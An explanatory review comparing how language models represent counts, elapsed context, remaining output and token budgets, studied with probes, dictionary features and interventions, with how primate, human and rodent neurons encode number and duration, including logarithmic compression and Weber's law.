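# How language models internally track counts, elapsed context and remaining budgets, compared with magnitude coding in the brain

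## What a language model can and cannot measure about itself

A language model is a neural network that computes which piece of text is likely to come next in a passage. Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on these models. The text they process doesn't come with measurements of its length, the time elapsed or the budget remaining, yet the models often act as if they had such measurements. For instance, they can break lines close to a fixed width. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, have found internal activity that tracks several of these quantities. Some of it resembles the way brains handle magnitude, meaning how much or how many of something there is. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) compares position-tracking activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku with place cells, neurons in mice that respond when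 the animal is at a particular spot. Judging such comparisons requires knowing what information reaches the model.

### From text to tokens and back

Software called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each with an integer. Gurnee and colleagues point out that these integers are the only "sensory" input a language model has. The integer for "seven" does not record that the word has five letters, but a model can learn such facts in training from the texts in which the token occurs.

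To produce output, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software draws one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the answer or the software cuts it off. Claude Platform Docs' *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. Many of Anthropic's Claude models have a window of one million tokens, and the others have 200,000. Developer instructions, tool descriptions, images and earlier turns of the conversation all take up room in the window.

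Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer every token has its own vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer of the network adds something to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the starting vector for the token, Attn_k is the contribution of the attention heads in layer k, and MLP_k is the contribution of that layer's feed-forward network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel between layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different directions can hold different information. Information written by one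 layer stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, so the stream is the place to look for a running count, if the model keeps one.

The feed-forward network handles each token separately, so only attention heads carry information from one token to another. For a given token, a head scores only that token and earlier ones, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It uses these weights to average the information it extracts from those tokens and adds the result to the residual stream. Unlike a sum, an average does not automatically grow with the number of tokens, so a transformer that counts has to compensate for this.

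### What the tokens determine

What a model computes at each token depends only on its trained weights and the tokens up to that point. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) use this in *How Much is Left?* to study finished answers, since feeding an answer back in a single pass gives the same internal states at each position as generating it. These states are therefore the same whether the model took a second or a minute to write a paragraph. A model can measure a quantity internally only to the extent that the tokens determine it.

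Gurnee and colleagues wrap the opening of the Gettysburg Address at 40 characters, which makes the first line "Four score and seven years ago our". Suppose each word, with the space before it, is one token, and a model writes 20 tokens per second.

| Position | Token | Characters so far | Characters left of 40 | Seconds elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four | 4 | 36 | 0.05 |
| 2 | score | 10 | 30 | 0.10 |
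| 3 | and | 14 | 26 | 0.15 |
| 4 | seven | 20 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | years | 26 | 14 | 0.25 |
| 6 | ago | 30 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 7 | our | 34 | 6 | 0.35 |

The next word, "fathers", needs eight characters including its space, but only six are left, so a line break follows. The model receives only the table's token column, as integers in row order. It can work out the number of characters so far if it has learned the length of each token and can add the lengths up.

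The number of characters left in a line is harder to measure, because no token gives the line width. The model has to infer it gradually from the line breaks. After the first break, the width could be anything from 34 to 41 characters. The second line of the speech is exactly 40 characters long, so the width must be 40 or 41. The fourth line breaks before "men", which would have brought it to 41, so the width must be 40. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts the breaks with high probability by the third line, before the text has narrowed the width to one value.

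The tokens don't record elapsed seconds. If the model ran at half the speed, the values in the last column would double and the rest of the table would stay the same.

The same test sorts the six quantities that matter for a model's sense of where it is and how much room it has.

| Quantity | Example | Availability to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a written number | "40" in a request to wrap at 40 characters | Printed in the input |
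| Elapsed context: tokens read and written so far | 7 at the end of the first line | Computable from the input |
| Count of items or characters | 34 characters in the first line | Computable from the input |
| Remaining output: tokens until the answer ends by itself | Unknown while the answer is under way | Only predictable |
| Token budget: a limit set from outside | A cutoff at 1,024 tokens | Absent, unless someone prints it |
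| Clock time | 0.35 seconds | Absent, unless someone prints it |

Even when a number is printed in the text, the model isn't given its size directly. The tokenizer's integer for "40" is arbitrary and unrelated to forty, so the model has to learn what size the token stands for.

The transformer architecture helps a model track elapsed context. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the starting vector h_0 as combining one part for the token and one for its position. Other designs add position at the attention step. Either way, the model gets information about order and distance, but this is not the same as having a total it can report. The exact total exists outside the model, and Anthropic's software returns it to the developer with every response, according to Claude Platform Docs.

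Remaining output differs from the quantities above it in the table because it lies in the future. If an answer will run to T tokens and the model is at token t, the remainder is T − t, but T is not yet fixed, because the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Merzouk and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answer the same grade-school maths problems ten times each. Answers averaged 227 tokens, and an answer's length typically differed by about 35 tokens from the median of the other nine, an uncertainty that no prediction from the prompt alone can remove.

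A developer or company sets a model's token budget, which may not appear in the model's input. In the same experiments, the software stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens, but the prompts didn't mention this limit. Llama-3.1-8B reached it in roughly a third of cases on a set of long reasoning problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 do receive the size of their total context window at the start and an update after each tool use. According to Claude Platform Docs, no other Claude model receives these notes, though developers can set an explicit task budget for some of the others.

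*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) identifies two indirect ways for a model to estimate clock time. It can use time markers such as a date, if the input contains any, or it can work from the number of tokens, if it has a rough estimate of how fast it runs. Token counts are almost useless for measuring a pause between two messages, because the model does not run during the pause and no new tokens appear. *ChronoState* (2026) therefore supplies the elapsed time from outside, through a separate channel that bypasses the visible prompt.

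### Features, probes and interventions

A model does not necessarily compute a quantity just because it is computable. Researchers use three main tools to look for the quantity in the residual stream and find out whether the model computes it.

One approach is to break the internal state down into features, which are directions that are active when some recognisable property is present. The usual method, dictionary learning, approximates each state h as D·z, where the columns of D are the candidate directions and z gives the strength of each, with nearly all of its entries zero. The properties are not specified in advance, so a feature that turns out to follow a count is a real discovery. However, the method is a weak basis for more detailed claims. Barez and colleagues report that two runs on the same data with different random seeds often share fewer than half of their features. Larger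 dictionaries split one feature into several. A general feature can also fail to activate because a more specific one covers some of the same cases. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not respond to "short" if the dictionary has a separate entry for that word. The number of features that cover a range of counts therefore depends partly on the dictionary, so comparing them to neurons recorded with an electrode requires caution.

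To build a linear probe, a researcher picks a quantity, collects internal states h for which its value is known, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b comes as close to the value as possible. If the probe also works on new states, those states contain the information in a form that a linear readout can extract. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the limits of the method, and the main one is that a probe can succeed on information the model never uses. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the model may hold the quantity in a form that no linear readout can recover. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes this distinction between information that is present and information that is linearly decodable.

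Even the direction a probe finds can be misleading. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared ordinary least-squares probes with ridge probes, which are penalized for relying on directions in which the activity hardly varies. The ordinary probes decoded their target well, but changing the state along their directions did not have the expected effect on the network. Ridge probes largely avoided this problem when the penalty was chosen with these interventions in mind. This matters for counts and lengths because probes can easily fit them well.

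Researchers intervene by changing a model's internal state and observing the output. Ablation removes part of the state, for example by replacing h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w to erase the direction w. Patching copies part of the state from a run on one input into a run on another. Steering adds a multiple of a direction, αw/‖w‖, to the state. An effect on the output is evidence of a causal role, and neither features nor probes alone can provide such evidence. The absence of an effect is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues note, the model may also store the same information elsewhere.

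Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied probes and patching to the same counting task. Their network was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches much as a language model processes tokens. They trained it to count between one and ten black shapes without error. When they copied the middle-layer state at one shape in a two-shape image onto the same shape in a one-shape image, the answer changed from one to two, even though probes could recover the total from these middle-layer states only poorly. In the final layers, probes recovered the total from the shape patches with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping the states did not change the answer.

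Their tentative explanation is that by then the count had moved to a separate summary token, from which the network gives its answer. Patching also had limits. Copying the state of one shape from a three-shape image into a one-shape image raised the answer to two but never to three, so those states influenced the count without holding it exactly. This is one small network on artificial images, but there is no obvious reason why language models would be different.

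### Codes, and what to ask of them

A code is the rule that links a quantity to internal activity. Some neuroscientists use a stricter definition. *Time Is of the Essence*, a review of neural coding, reserves the word in its strong sense for activity that the rest of the nervous system uses, and *Decoding the Brain* criticises the habit of inferring what a brain represents from what an experimenter can decode. The looser definition is useful for studying language models because researchers can describe a code before they know whether the model uses it, and they don't yet know this for most of the quantities in the table.

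The first question about a code is its shape. A unit may respond most strongly at one preferred value, or its response may keep rising as the value increases. High values may be spaced as far apart as low ones, or they may be closer together. Probes can obscure this shape. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a straight-line readout to the character count that explained 98.5% of the variance, although the states lie along a twisting curve.

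A code that distinguishes 10 from 11 may not reliably distinguish 110 from 111, and beyond some point the activity may stop changing even as the quantity keeps growing.

The last question is whether any other part of the system uses the encoded information. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that information available in one brain area plays no role in producing behaviour if it reaches no other part of the system. It is still unknown whether language models use their internal estimates of how much output remains. Merzouk and colleagues could lengthen or shorten a model's answers by steering along the direction their probe had found, but they did not compare this with steering along a random direction. They also state that the result does not show that the model uses the estimate when it is not being steered.

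## How primate and human brains encode number and duration

Neuroscientists have recorded from single neurons while monkeys, rats and people judged how many things they saw or how much time had passed. A neuron's tuning curve plots its firing rate, the number of brief electrical pulses (spikes) it sends per second, against a quantity. Some neurons fire most at one value and less on either side of it. Others have a monotonic code, meaning their firing rate only rises or only falls as the quantity grows. Both types respond to groups of dots in the monkey brain, and researchers still disagree about how the two are related.

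### Neurons with a preferred number

Most of the evidence from monkeys comes from a matching task. The monkey grips a lever and sees a picture with several dots for less than a second. The dots disappear for one second, then a new picture appears. If it has as many dots as the first, the monkey earns juice by letting go of the lever. Otherwise it has to hold on until a matching picture appears. The dots change size and position every time, and in some pictures the total dot area or density is kept equal, so the monkey can't succeed by judging how much black is on the screen.

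Nieder and Miller (2003), in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, recorded from 352 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while two rhesus monkeys viewed one to five dots and then remembered the number during a delay. The number affected the firing of 131 neurons while the dots were on the screen and 111 during the delay. Plotted against the number of dots, each of these neurons' firing rates peaked at a preferred number and fell off on either side. The curves were wider for neurons with higher preferred numbers, and they sloped more gently towards high numbers than towards low ones. On a logarithmic axis, where equal ratios are equally far apart, the curves became nearly symmetric and about equally wide.

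Tests with no more than five dots cannot rule out that a neuron that seems to prefer five fires even faster at six or seven, or that tuned neurons belong to a special system for small numbers. Nieder and Merten (2007), in *A Labeled-Line Code for Small and Large Numerosities*, therefore tested two monkeys with up to 30 dots. Of 519 prefrontal neurons, 150 were selective for number while the dots were visible and 138 during the delay. All the selective neurons had peaked tuning curves, and their preferred numbers covered the range from 1 to 30.

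Neurons tuned to number also exist further back, in the parietal cortex. *The Evolutionary and Developmental Foundations of Mathematics* locates them in the ventral intraparietal area, although Gross (2007), in *Neurons for Numerosity*, notes that early studies found a much smaller share of them there than in prefrontal cortex. Some prefrontal neurons respond to the number of sounds as well as the number of visual items. Nieder (2017), in *Magnitude Codes for Cross-Modal Working Memory in the Primate Frontal Association Cortex*, reports that in a version of the task that mixed dots with sounds, 13% of the recorded neurons were tuned to number during the delay for both dots and sounds.

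The first recordings of this kind from single human neurons came from nine patients with a history of epilepsy, reported in *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers* (Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues, 2018). The patients had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus. They did arithmetic instead of matching. They saw a number from 1 to 5, as dots or a numeral, then an instruction to add or subtract, then another number. Of 585 neurons, 16% responded to the number of dots whatever their layout. Each of the five numbers had neurons that responded most strongly to it, and five had the most.

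Only 3% of the neurons were selective for numerals, and six neurons responded to both numerals and dots. The tuning curves for numerals were also sharper. A neuron that fired most for the numeral 3 fired much less for 2 and 4, and only slightly less still for 1 and 5. A classifier that used the dot neurons identified the number correctly 66% of the time, against 20% by chance, and its mistakes were mostly close to the correct number. With the numeral neurons, it was right 39% of the time, and its mistakes hardly depended on numerical distance. Findings about groups of dots may therefore not apply to written numbers, which are the kind language models mostly process.

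Like probes on a language model, these recordings don't show whether the activity affects the decision, but comparing errors with correct responses provides a partial check. Nieder (2017) reports that when monkeys misjudged a number, prefrontal neurons had responded less strongly than usual to their preferred number during the delay. Kutter and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because their patients hardly ever made errors. In *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex* (2026), monkeys had to make as many hand movements as a picture instructed. Activity in the ventral intraparietal area predicted how many movements they would make, even when they made too many or too few. This links the neurons closely to behaviour, but the evidence is still correlational.

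### Why 40 and 50 are as hard to tell apart as 4 and 5

A bell-shaped tuning curve on a logarithmic axis has the formula

r(n) = r_max · exp(−(ln n − ln n0)² / 2s²)

where r(n) is the firing rate at n items, n0 is the preferred number, r_max is the rate at n0, and s is the width of the curve on the logarithmic axis. Because ln n − ln n0 equals ln(n/n0), the rate depends only on the ratio of n to n0.

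Suppose s is 0.5. A neuron that prefers 4 items fires at half its maximum rate or more from about 2.2 to 7.2 items, and one that prefers 40 does so from about 22 to 72. On a linear axis, the second curve is ten times as wide as the first, and both extend further toward larger numbers than toward smaller ones. Nieder and Miller found this same widening and asymmetry. The first neuron still fires at 90% of its maximum for 5 items. The second fires at 90% for 50 items, and at 41 its rate is only about 0.1% below its maximum.

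A neuron at its peak is a poor guide to small differences, because the curve is flat there. Neurons with a slope near the two numbers help more, so the calculation has to include all of them. Assume that preferred numbers are evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis, with ρ neurons per unit of ln n, and that all neurons have the same s, the same r_max and independent noise of standard deviation σ. The difference between the population's responses to n1 and n2, in units of noise, is called d′. Squaring each neuron's difference in firing, dividing by σ² and adding up gives

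d′² = (2√π · ρ · s · r_max² / σ²) · (1 − exp(−(ln(n2/n1))² / 4s²))

The two numbers affect d′ only through their ratio. Since ln(5/4) and ln(50/40) are both 0.223, the population separates 40 from 50 exactly as well as 4 from 5. For 40 and 41, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.025, so d′ is about a ninth as large.

Under Weber's law, the smallest difference that an observer can reliably detect is a fixed fraction of the magnitude, called the Weber fraction. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* (Nieder, 2020) reports an average Weber fraction of 0.36 for two monkeys tested with small numbers. At 4 dots, this corresponds to a difference of about 1.4, so the monkeys often mistook 5 for 4. With 4 to 30 dots, two monkeys and 20 human adults all averaged 0.55. The people saw the pictures too briefly to count the dots. The figures for the two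 ranges aren't directly comparable, because the wrong answers in the experiment with larger numbers were further from the right one, so the task demanded less precision.

The assumptions behind the formula hold only approximately. If preferred numbers are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, the share of neurons preferring a number n should fall in proportion to 1/n. In the recordings with up to 30 dots, 1 was the most common preferred number and higher numbers became steadily rarer, but 26, 28 and 30 were slightly more common than expected while the dots were visible. The formula also excludes zero, which has no logarithm. But in *Single-neuron representation of nonsymbolic and symbolic number zero*, Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2024) found neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that respond to empty sets and to the numeral 0. The brain's scale must therefore depart from a pure logarithm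 at its low end.

The average neuron was also less precise than the monkey. Nieder and Miller found that the neural curves were 1.5 times as wide as the curves for the monkeys' choices for all numbers. One explanation they consider is that decisions rely mainly on the most sensitive neurons.

### Numbers up to about four

People can usually recognise up to about four items at a glance, without counting and almost without error, an ability psychologists call subitizing. Kutter and her colleagues studied the neurons behind it in *Distinct neuronal representation of small and large numbers*. Participants saw a group of dots and said whether the number was odd or even. They answered quickly and made practically no mistakes with up to four dots, but beyond that, errors and thinking time increased with the number (Medical Xpress, *Nerve cells can detect small numbers of things*, 2023).

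An odd-or-even question is a demanding test because every miscount by one gives the wrong answer. If the brain coded all numbers on a single logarithmic scale, errors should increase gradually as numbers grow. On such a scale, 3 and 4 are only slightly easier to tell apart than 4 and 5, because the ratios are 1.33 and 1.25. Noise low enough to confuse 3 and 4 in 1% of direct comparisons would confuse 4 and 5 in about 3.5% and 5 and 6 in about 7%. A long error-free stretch followed by a clear rise is therefore harder to explain without an extra mechanism for small numbers.

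Other experiments point to such a mechanism. Fornaciai and Park (2017), in *Distinct Neural Signatures for Very Small and Very Large Numerosities*, summarise behavioural work in which the smallest detectable difference is constant for very small numbers and grows only beyond the subitizing range. When dots are so numerous that they form a cluttered texture, this difference grows with the square root of their number, more slowly than Weber's law predicts. Their own EEG recordings also suggest that the brain processes very small and very large groups differently.

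Substantial evidence also supports a single system. On a logarithmic axis, the choice curves of Nieder and Merten's monkeys were equally wide for small and large numbers. *Distinct Cerebral Pathways for Object Identity and Number in Human Infants* cites a similar result for adults who tried to tap a given number of times without counting. The number of taps varied even when the target was small, and the variation followed the same law for small and large targets. In the brain-imaging study *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges* (2021), people viewed either 1 to 7 or 1 to 64 items, and a similar network of six maps responded in both cases.

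Imaging can't settle the question because it measures blood flow in patches that contain many neurons, and two populations could occupy the same patch. The findings are compatible if people use an approximate code for all numbers and also have a more precise way of handling the first four. They may not be able to use the more precise method when they tap without counting.

### Neurons that only rise or fall

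The lateral intraparietal area, which helps to plan eye movements, is close to the tuned parietal neurons. In *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007) recorded from 57 neurons there. The monkeys only had to look at a target. Before they did, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 dots appeared in the part of the visual field to which the neuron responded. The number of dots predicted how much juice the monkeys would get, but they got it whether or not they paid attention to the dots.

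Fourteen neurons fired faster as the number of dots grew, and 17 fired more slowly. Over the whole range, the first group's firing rate rose by about 22 spikes per second and the second group's fell by about 20. A separate test, which did not assume any particular relationship between number and firing rate, found that number affected 35 neurons, 30 of which fired most at either 2 or 32 dots. To rule out an effect of expected reward, the researchers used each number as the common picture in some blocks and as a rare picture that came with extra juice in others, and firing rates hardly changed.

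A simple description of these neurons comes from Chen and Verguts (2013), in *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?*, who use the formulas

f₊(n) = a · ln n + b + noise

f₋(n) = −c · ln n + d + noise

for rising and falling neurons. The constants, which an earlier study had fitted to Roitman and colleagues' data, are a = 9.01, b = 40.20, c = 5.34 and d = 54.6. A rising neuron then gains 6.2 spikes per second between 1 and 2 dots, 2.0 between 4 and 5, and 0.2 between 40 and 41. Between 40 and 50 it again gains 2.0. With constant noise, a monotonic code can therefore obey Weber's law just as a tuned one can, and the law alone doesn't reveal which code a brain uses.

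Under logarithmic compression, every doubling of the quantity adds the same 6.2 spikes per second, whereas under saturation the response hardly changes as the quantity keeps growing. A neuron whose firing rate rises with quantity must saturate at some point, because no neuron can fire infinitely fast. Brain imaging shows saturation on a larger scale. *On the functional independence of numerical acuity and visual working memory* (2024) reviews experiments in which people hold several items in visual memory. Activity in the intraparietal sulcus, the groove where many number neurons lie, increases up to the number of items the person can remember and then levels off, so it no longer shows how many items were in the picture.

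A tuned population saturates differently, failing only when the quantity lies well beyond the highest number any of its neurons prefers. A neuron that prefers 4 is almost silent at both 40 and 50, so its firing alone can't distinguish them, but the firing of neurons that prefer higher numbers can.

Roitman and colleagues suggest that monotonic neurons supply the input from which other neurons compute a preferred number, which would make the two codes stages of one process. Two established computer models of number work this way. One layer adds up the items, and the next combines that layer's outputs, adding some and subtracting others, so that each unit responds only within a limited range.

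The task may also affect whether neurons encode a quantity monotonically or are tuned to particular values. Monotonic neurons are useful for deciding which of two quantities is larger, since the higher firing rate gives the answer directly, while tuned neurons are useful for deciding whether two quantities are the same. Nieder (2017) compares number matching with a task in which monkeys judged whether one vibration was faster than another. Neurons in the frontal lobe encoded vibration frequency monotonically, in some of the same areas where number neurons were tuned. Nieder predicts that monkeys trained to pick the larger of two numbers would develop a monotonic code for number. At the time of his review, nobody had tested this by training the same monkeys on both tasks.

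### When noise looks like tuning

The disagreement sharpened when Viswanathan and Nieder reported number-tuned neurons in monkeys that had never learned to judge number. These neurons preferred 1 or 5 more often than 2, 3 or 4. Chen and Verguts showed that neurons with no true preference for any number could produce the same pattern.

Chen and Verguts simulated 50 rising and 50 falling neurons for each of two brain areas and recorded their responses to the numbers from 1 to 5. Following the original analysis, they took the number with the highest response as each neuron's preferred number. Without noise, half of the neurons would prefer 5 and half would prefer 1. But a rising neuron gains only 2.0 spikes per second between 4 and 5, and the noise had a standard deviation of 2 in the simulated prefrontal cortex and 4 in the parietal area, so noise could easily make a neuron fire more at 4 than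 at 5. When they averaged all the neurons that seemed to prefer 4, they got a convincing bell-shaped curve around 4 because they had selected neurons that responded most to that number.

In the simulation, as in the parietal data, more neurons preferred 4 than 3, and more preferred 3 than 2. Compression explains this pattern. The firing rates of rising neurons change little between 4 and 5, so noise often shifts their peak from 5 down to 4. Falling neurons lose 3.7 spikes per second between 1 and 2, so their peak at 1 is more stable.

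The best way to defend the claim that neurons are tuned to number is to repeat the measurement, because a peak produced by noise should appear at a different number in new data. Nieder and Merten had already split each neuron's trials into random halves and determined the preferred number in each. The two results correlated at 0.80 while the dots were visible and 0.76 during the delay. Kutter and colleagues later found a correlation of 0.83 for dots in their patients. They didn't address the simulation by name, but they concluded that the patients' neurons were tuned and not monotonic.

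High correlations are not decisive, however, because a purely monotonic population would also produce a positive correlation. Rising neurons would prefer 4 or 5 in both halves, and falling neurons would prefer 1 or 2. The patients were tested only up to 5, and 5 was the most common preferred number, as expected if many neurons were rising.

The wider range of numbers gives stronger evidence for tuned neurons. With the constants from the simulation, a rising neuron fires 14.5 spikes per second more at 30 dots than at 6, and a falling neuron fires 9.6 more at 1 than at 6. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 would almost never make either of them peak at 6, yet some prefrontal neurons in monkeys do peak there. But these monkeys had learned to match numbers, so the finding doesn't show whether untrained animals have tuned neurons. Nieder (2017) still counts the neurons in untrained monkeys as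 tuned, without discussing the simulation.

In a perceptual test reported in *Visual adaptation reveals multichannel coding for numerosity* (2023), people viewed 50 dots until their vision adapted and then estimated the number of dots in other groups. They underestimated groups smaller than 50 and overestimated larger ones. Many channels tuned to different numbers would produce this pattern, because adaptation weakens the channels around 50 and shifts the balance towards those further away. A system that compared one channel whose response rises with number and one whose response falls would produce errors in only one direction. The effect extended from 10 to 250 dots, so the channels that adapt seem to respond to a wide range of numbers, and it isn't clear how they correspond to single neurons.

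### Elapsed time

Duration raises the same questions about shape and spacing. Time cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire one after another following an event, each at its own delay. Cao, Bladon and colleagues (2022), in *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed*, tested whether their sequence is logarithmic. If it is, the nth cell peaks at

t_n = t0 · bⁿ

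where t0 is the peak time of the earliest cell and b is a constant larger than one. With t0 = 1 second and b = 2, the peaks come at 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. The gap to the next peak is (b − 1) · t_n, so it grows in proportion to the elapsed time. For neighbouring cells to keep overlapping by the same amount, the period in which each cell fires must lengthen in proportion too. The number of cells that peak around time t must fall as 1/t, which puts as many of them between 1 and 2 seconds as between 4 and 8.

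To test these predictions, the researchers had four rats run on a treadmill for eight seconds while remembering an object. They identified 159 time cells among 625 neurons and analysed 131. Earlier studies had averaged each cell's firing over many trials, which can make brief responses look broad if their timing varies from trial to trial. Cao and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to estimate the timing in each trial separately. The timing varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than one second in 45 cells.

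After they removed this variation, the width still grew linearly, by about 0.14 seconds per second of delay. They modeled the density of the peaks as proportional to t^−α, where α = 0 means the peaks are evenly spaced in time and α = 1 means they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. They estimated α at 0.92 (95% credible interval 0.73 to 1.11), which rules out even spacing in time and is consistent with logarithmic spacing or slightly weaker compression. The rats moved more in the first two seconds, which could have distorted the result, but compression appeared both in cells that peaked during those two seconds and in cells that peaked later.

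These findings come from rats, and equally precise evidence is lacking for primates. Cao and colleagues cite several recordings from monkeys, including some from the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, in which cells fire in a similarly compressed sequence. According to Nieder (2017), neurons in another frontal area, the pre-supplementary motor area, are tuned to particular time intervals when monkeys push a button in rhythm.

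Other neurons mark time by ramping, meaning their firing rate rises or falls throughout the interval. Kim, Kim and Jung (2018), in *Distinct Dynamics of Striatal and Prefrontal Neural Activity During Temporal Discrimination*, trained rats to classify intervals between 3.0 and 4.8 seconds as short or long. They recorded from the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives input from the cortex, and compared it with their earlier recordings from the prefrontal cortex. About 26% of the prefrontal neurons ramped through the entire longest interval, compared with 17% and 13% in the two parts of the striatum they studied, where most neurons fired in short bursts.

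The researchers then tested whether each neuron's activity followed elapsed time or its logarithm more closely. In the prefrontal cortex, the logarithm fit better at every interval length, while in the striatum neither fit significantly better. Even in the prefrontal cortex the difference was tiny. For the shortest interval, logarithmic time explained 9.6% of the variance and linear time explained 9.2%. The two regions differed more noticeably in precision. Prefrontal activity distinguished successive moments less and less well as the interval went on, while the striatum stayed about equally precise after the first half-second.

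The rats' errors suggest that the prefrontal signal matters for their choices. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on correct trials and applied it to error trials. The classifier was right less than half the time in all three brain areas, because the activity usually matched the rat's mistaken answer rather than the true duration. The effect was strongest in the prefrontal cortex.

### A logarithmic scale or growing noise

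Weber's law can also be explained without compression. The brain may represent numbers or durations on a linear scale, with 41 as far from 40 as 5 is from 4, but with noise that grows in proportion to the magnitude. Large numbers would then be harder to tell apart because their representations are noisier. The logarithmic account instead assumes constant noise on a compressed scale, where large numbers lie closer together.

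The two accounts make nearly identical predictions. On a linear scale with growing noise, the internal value for n items is

x = n · (1 + w·z)

where z is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and w sets the size of the noise. Taking logarithms gives

ln x = ln n + ln(1 + w·z) ≈ ln n + w·z

when w is small. This is a logarithmic scale with constant noise w. If the observer simply picks the larger internal value, taking logarithms first makes no difference to the choice, since it never changes which of two positive values is larger.

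The table gives the share of correct answers when judging which group is larger, using a w of 0.2 as an example. This is about the relative spread that Nieder (2020) reports for people who tap a set number of times without counting.

| Numbers compared | Logarithmic scale, constant noise | Linear scale, growing noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| 40 and 50 | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| 40 and 41 | 53.5% | 53.5% |
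| 4 and 6 | 92.4% | 91.7% |
| 4 and 8 | 99.3% | 98.7% |

Detecting most of these gaps would take an enormous number of trials. A more general problem, which Nieder and Miller take from earlier work on perception, is that a choice results from several stages of processing, each of which may have its own scale. A linear code followed by a compressed comparison can lead to the same choices as a compressed code followed by a linear comparison.

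The shape of the tuning curves offers better evidence. On a linear axis, the curves should be symmetric if the coding is linear and have a longer tail towards high numbers if it is logarithmic. Nieder and Miller fitted symmetric bell curves to their data on both linear and logarithmic axes. While the dots were visible, the average fit (r², where 1 is perfect) was 0.72 on the linear axis and 0.89 on the logarithmic one. During the delay it was 0.84 and 0.96. The logarithmic axis also gave a better fit to the monkeys' choices, but by a smaller margin (0.98 against 0.93). The researchers acknowledge that such differences are bound to be small, because a slightly lopsided curve resembles a symmetric one.

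In an influential version of the linear account, a mental accumulator adds a fixed amount per item, and most of the imprecision arises in memory. Nieder and Miller found that compression was already present while the dots were on the screen and didn't increase during the delay that followed. This is evidence against memory as the main source of the imprecision.

The recordings are stronger evidence for compression than for a logarithmic scale in particular. A cube-root scale fitted Nieder and Miller's neurons almost as well, with a fit of 0.86 while the dots were visible. With up to 30 dots, Nieder and Merten found no significant difference between the logarithmic scale and two power functions. In the lateral intraparietal area, a logarithm fitted slightly better than a straight line for neurons whose firing fell as magnitude increased, but the two fitted equally well for neurons whose firing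 rose. Any of these compressed scales may help the brain, because compression lets a limited range of firing rates cover a wide range of magnitudes.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the brain tracks duration on two scales in parallel, a logarithmic one in the prefrontal cortex and a linear one in the striatum. This remains a hypothesis, because they recorded the two areas in different rats and the striatal data didn't favour a linear scale over a logarithmic one. As a next step, they propose disrupting the prefrontal cortex to see how the timing signals in the striatum change.

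## Whether models compress written numbers logarithmically

A language model has to learn the size of a written number from the texts that contain it. Several research groups have studied how small open models represent this size internally. One found numbers spaced logarithmically, much as in the monkey prefrontal cortex. Others found a linear code, a separate circle for each decimal digit, or a mixture of waves. All four descriptions can be true of the same model. Logarithmic spacing has attracted the most interest because a theory from neuroscience predicts it.

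### Why an efficient code can be logarithmic

According to the theory of efficient coding, a sensory system uses its limited resources to carry as much information as possible about the values it usually encounters. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016) applied this theory to a population of tuned neurons in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*. Suppose a quantity s occurs with probability density p(s) and is encoded by N neurons with an average total firing rate of at most R. The population can vary d(s), the number of neurons per unit of s, and g(s), the strength of their responses. Tuning curves are narrower where neurons are denser, so neighbouring curves always overlap equally.

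The precision of the code at s, meaning one divided by the variance of the best estimate, is then proportional to d(s)² · g(s). The average logarithm of the precision sets a lower bound on the information transmitted, so the best population solves

maximise ∫ p(s) · ln[d(s)² · g(s)] ds, with ∫ d(s) ds = N and ∫ p(s) · g(s) ds = R

At the maximum, moving a neuron from one value to another gains nothing. The gain from extra density at s is 2p(s)/d(s), so this ratio must be the same everywhere, which gives d(s) = N · p(s). The same reasoning makes g(s) constant. The smallest detectable difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the precision:

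δ(s) ∝ 1 / (N · √R · p(s))

Common values therefore get more neurons and finer discrimination. If p(s) = c/s, the number of neurons with preferred values between s1 and s2 is

∫ (N · c/s) ds = N · c · ln(s2/s1)

Ranges that span equal ratios, such as 1 to 10 and 10 to 100, get equal numbers of neurons, so the scale is logarithmic. The discrimination threshold δ(s) grows in proportion to s, which is Weber's law. If all values were equally common, the same formula would give evenly spaced neurons and a linear scale.

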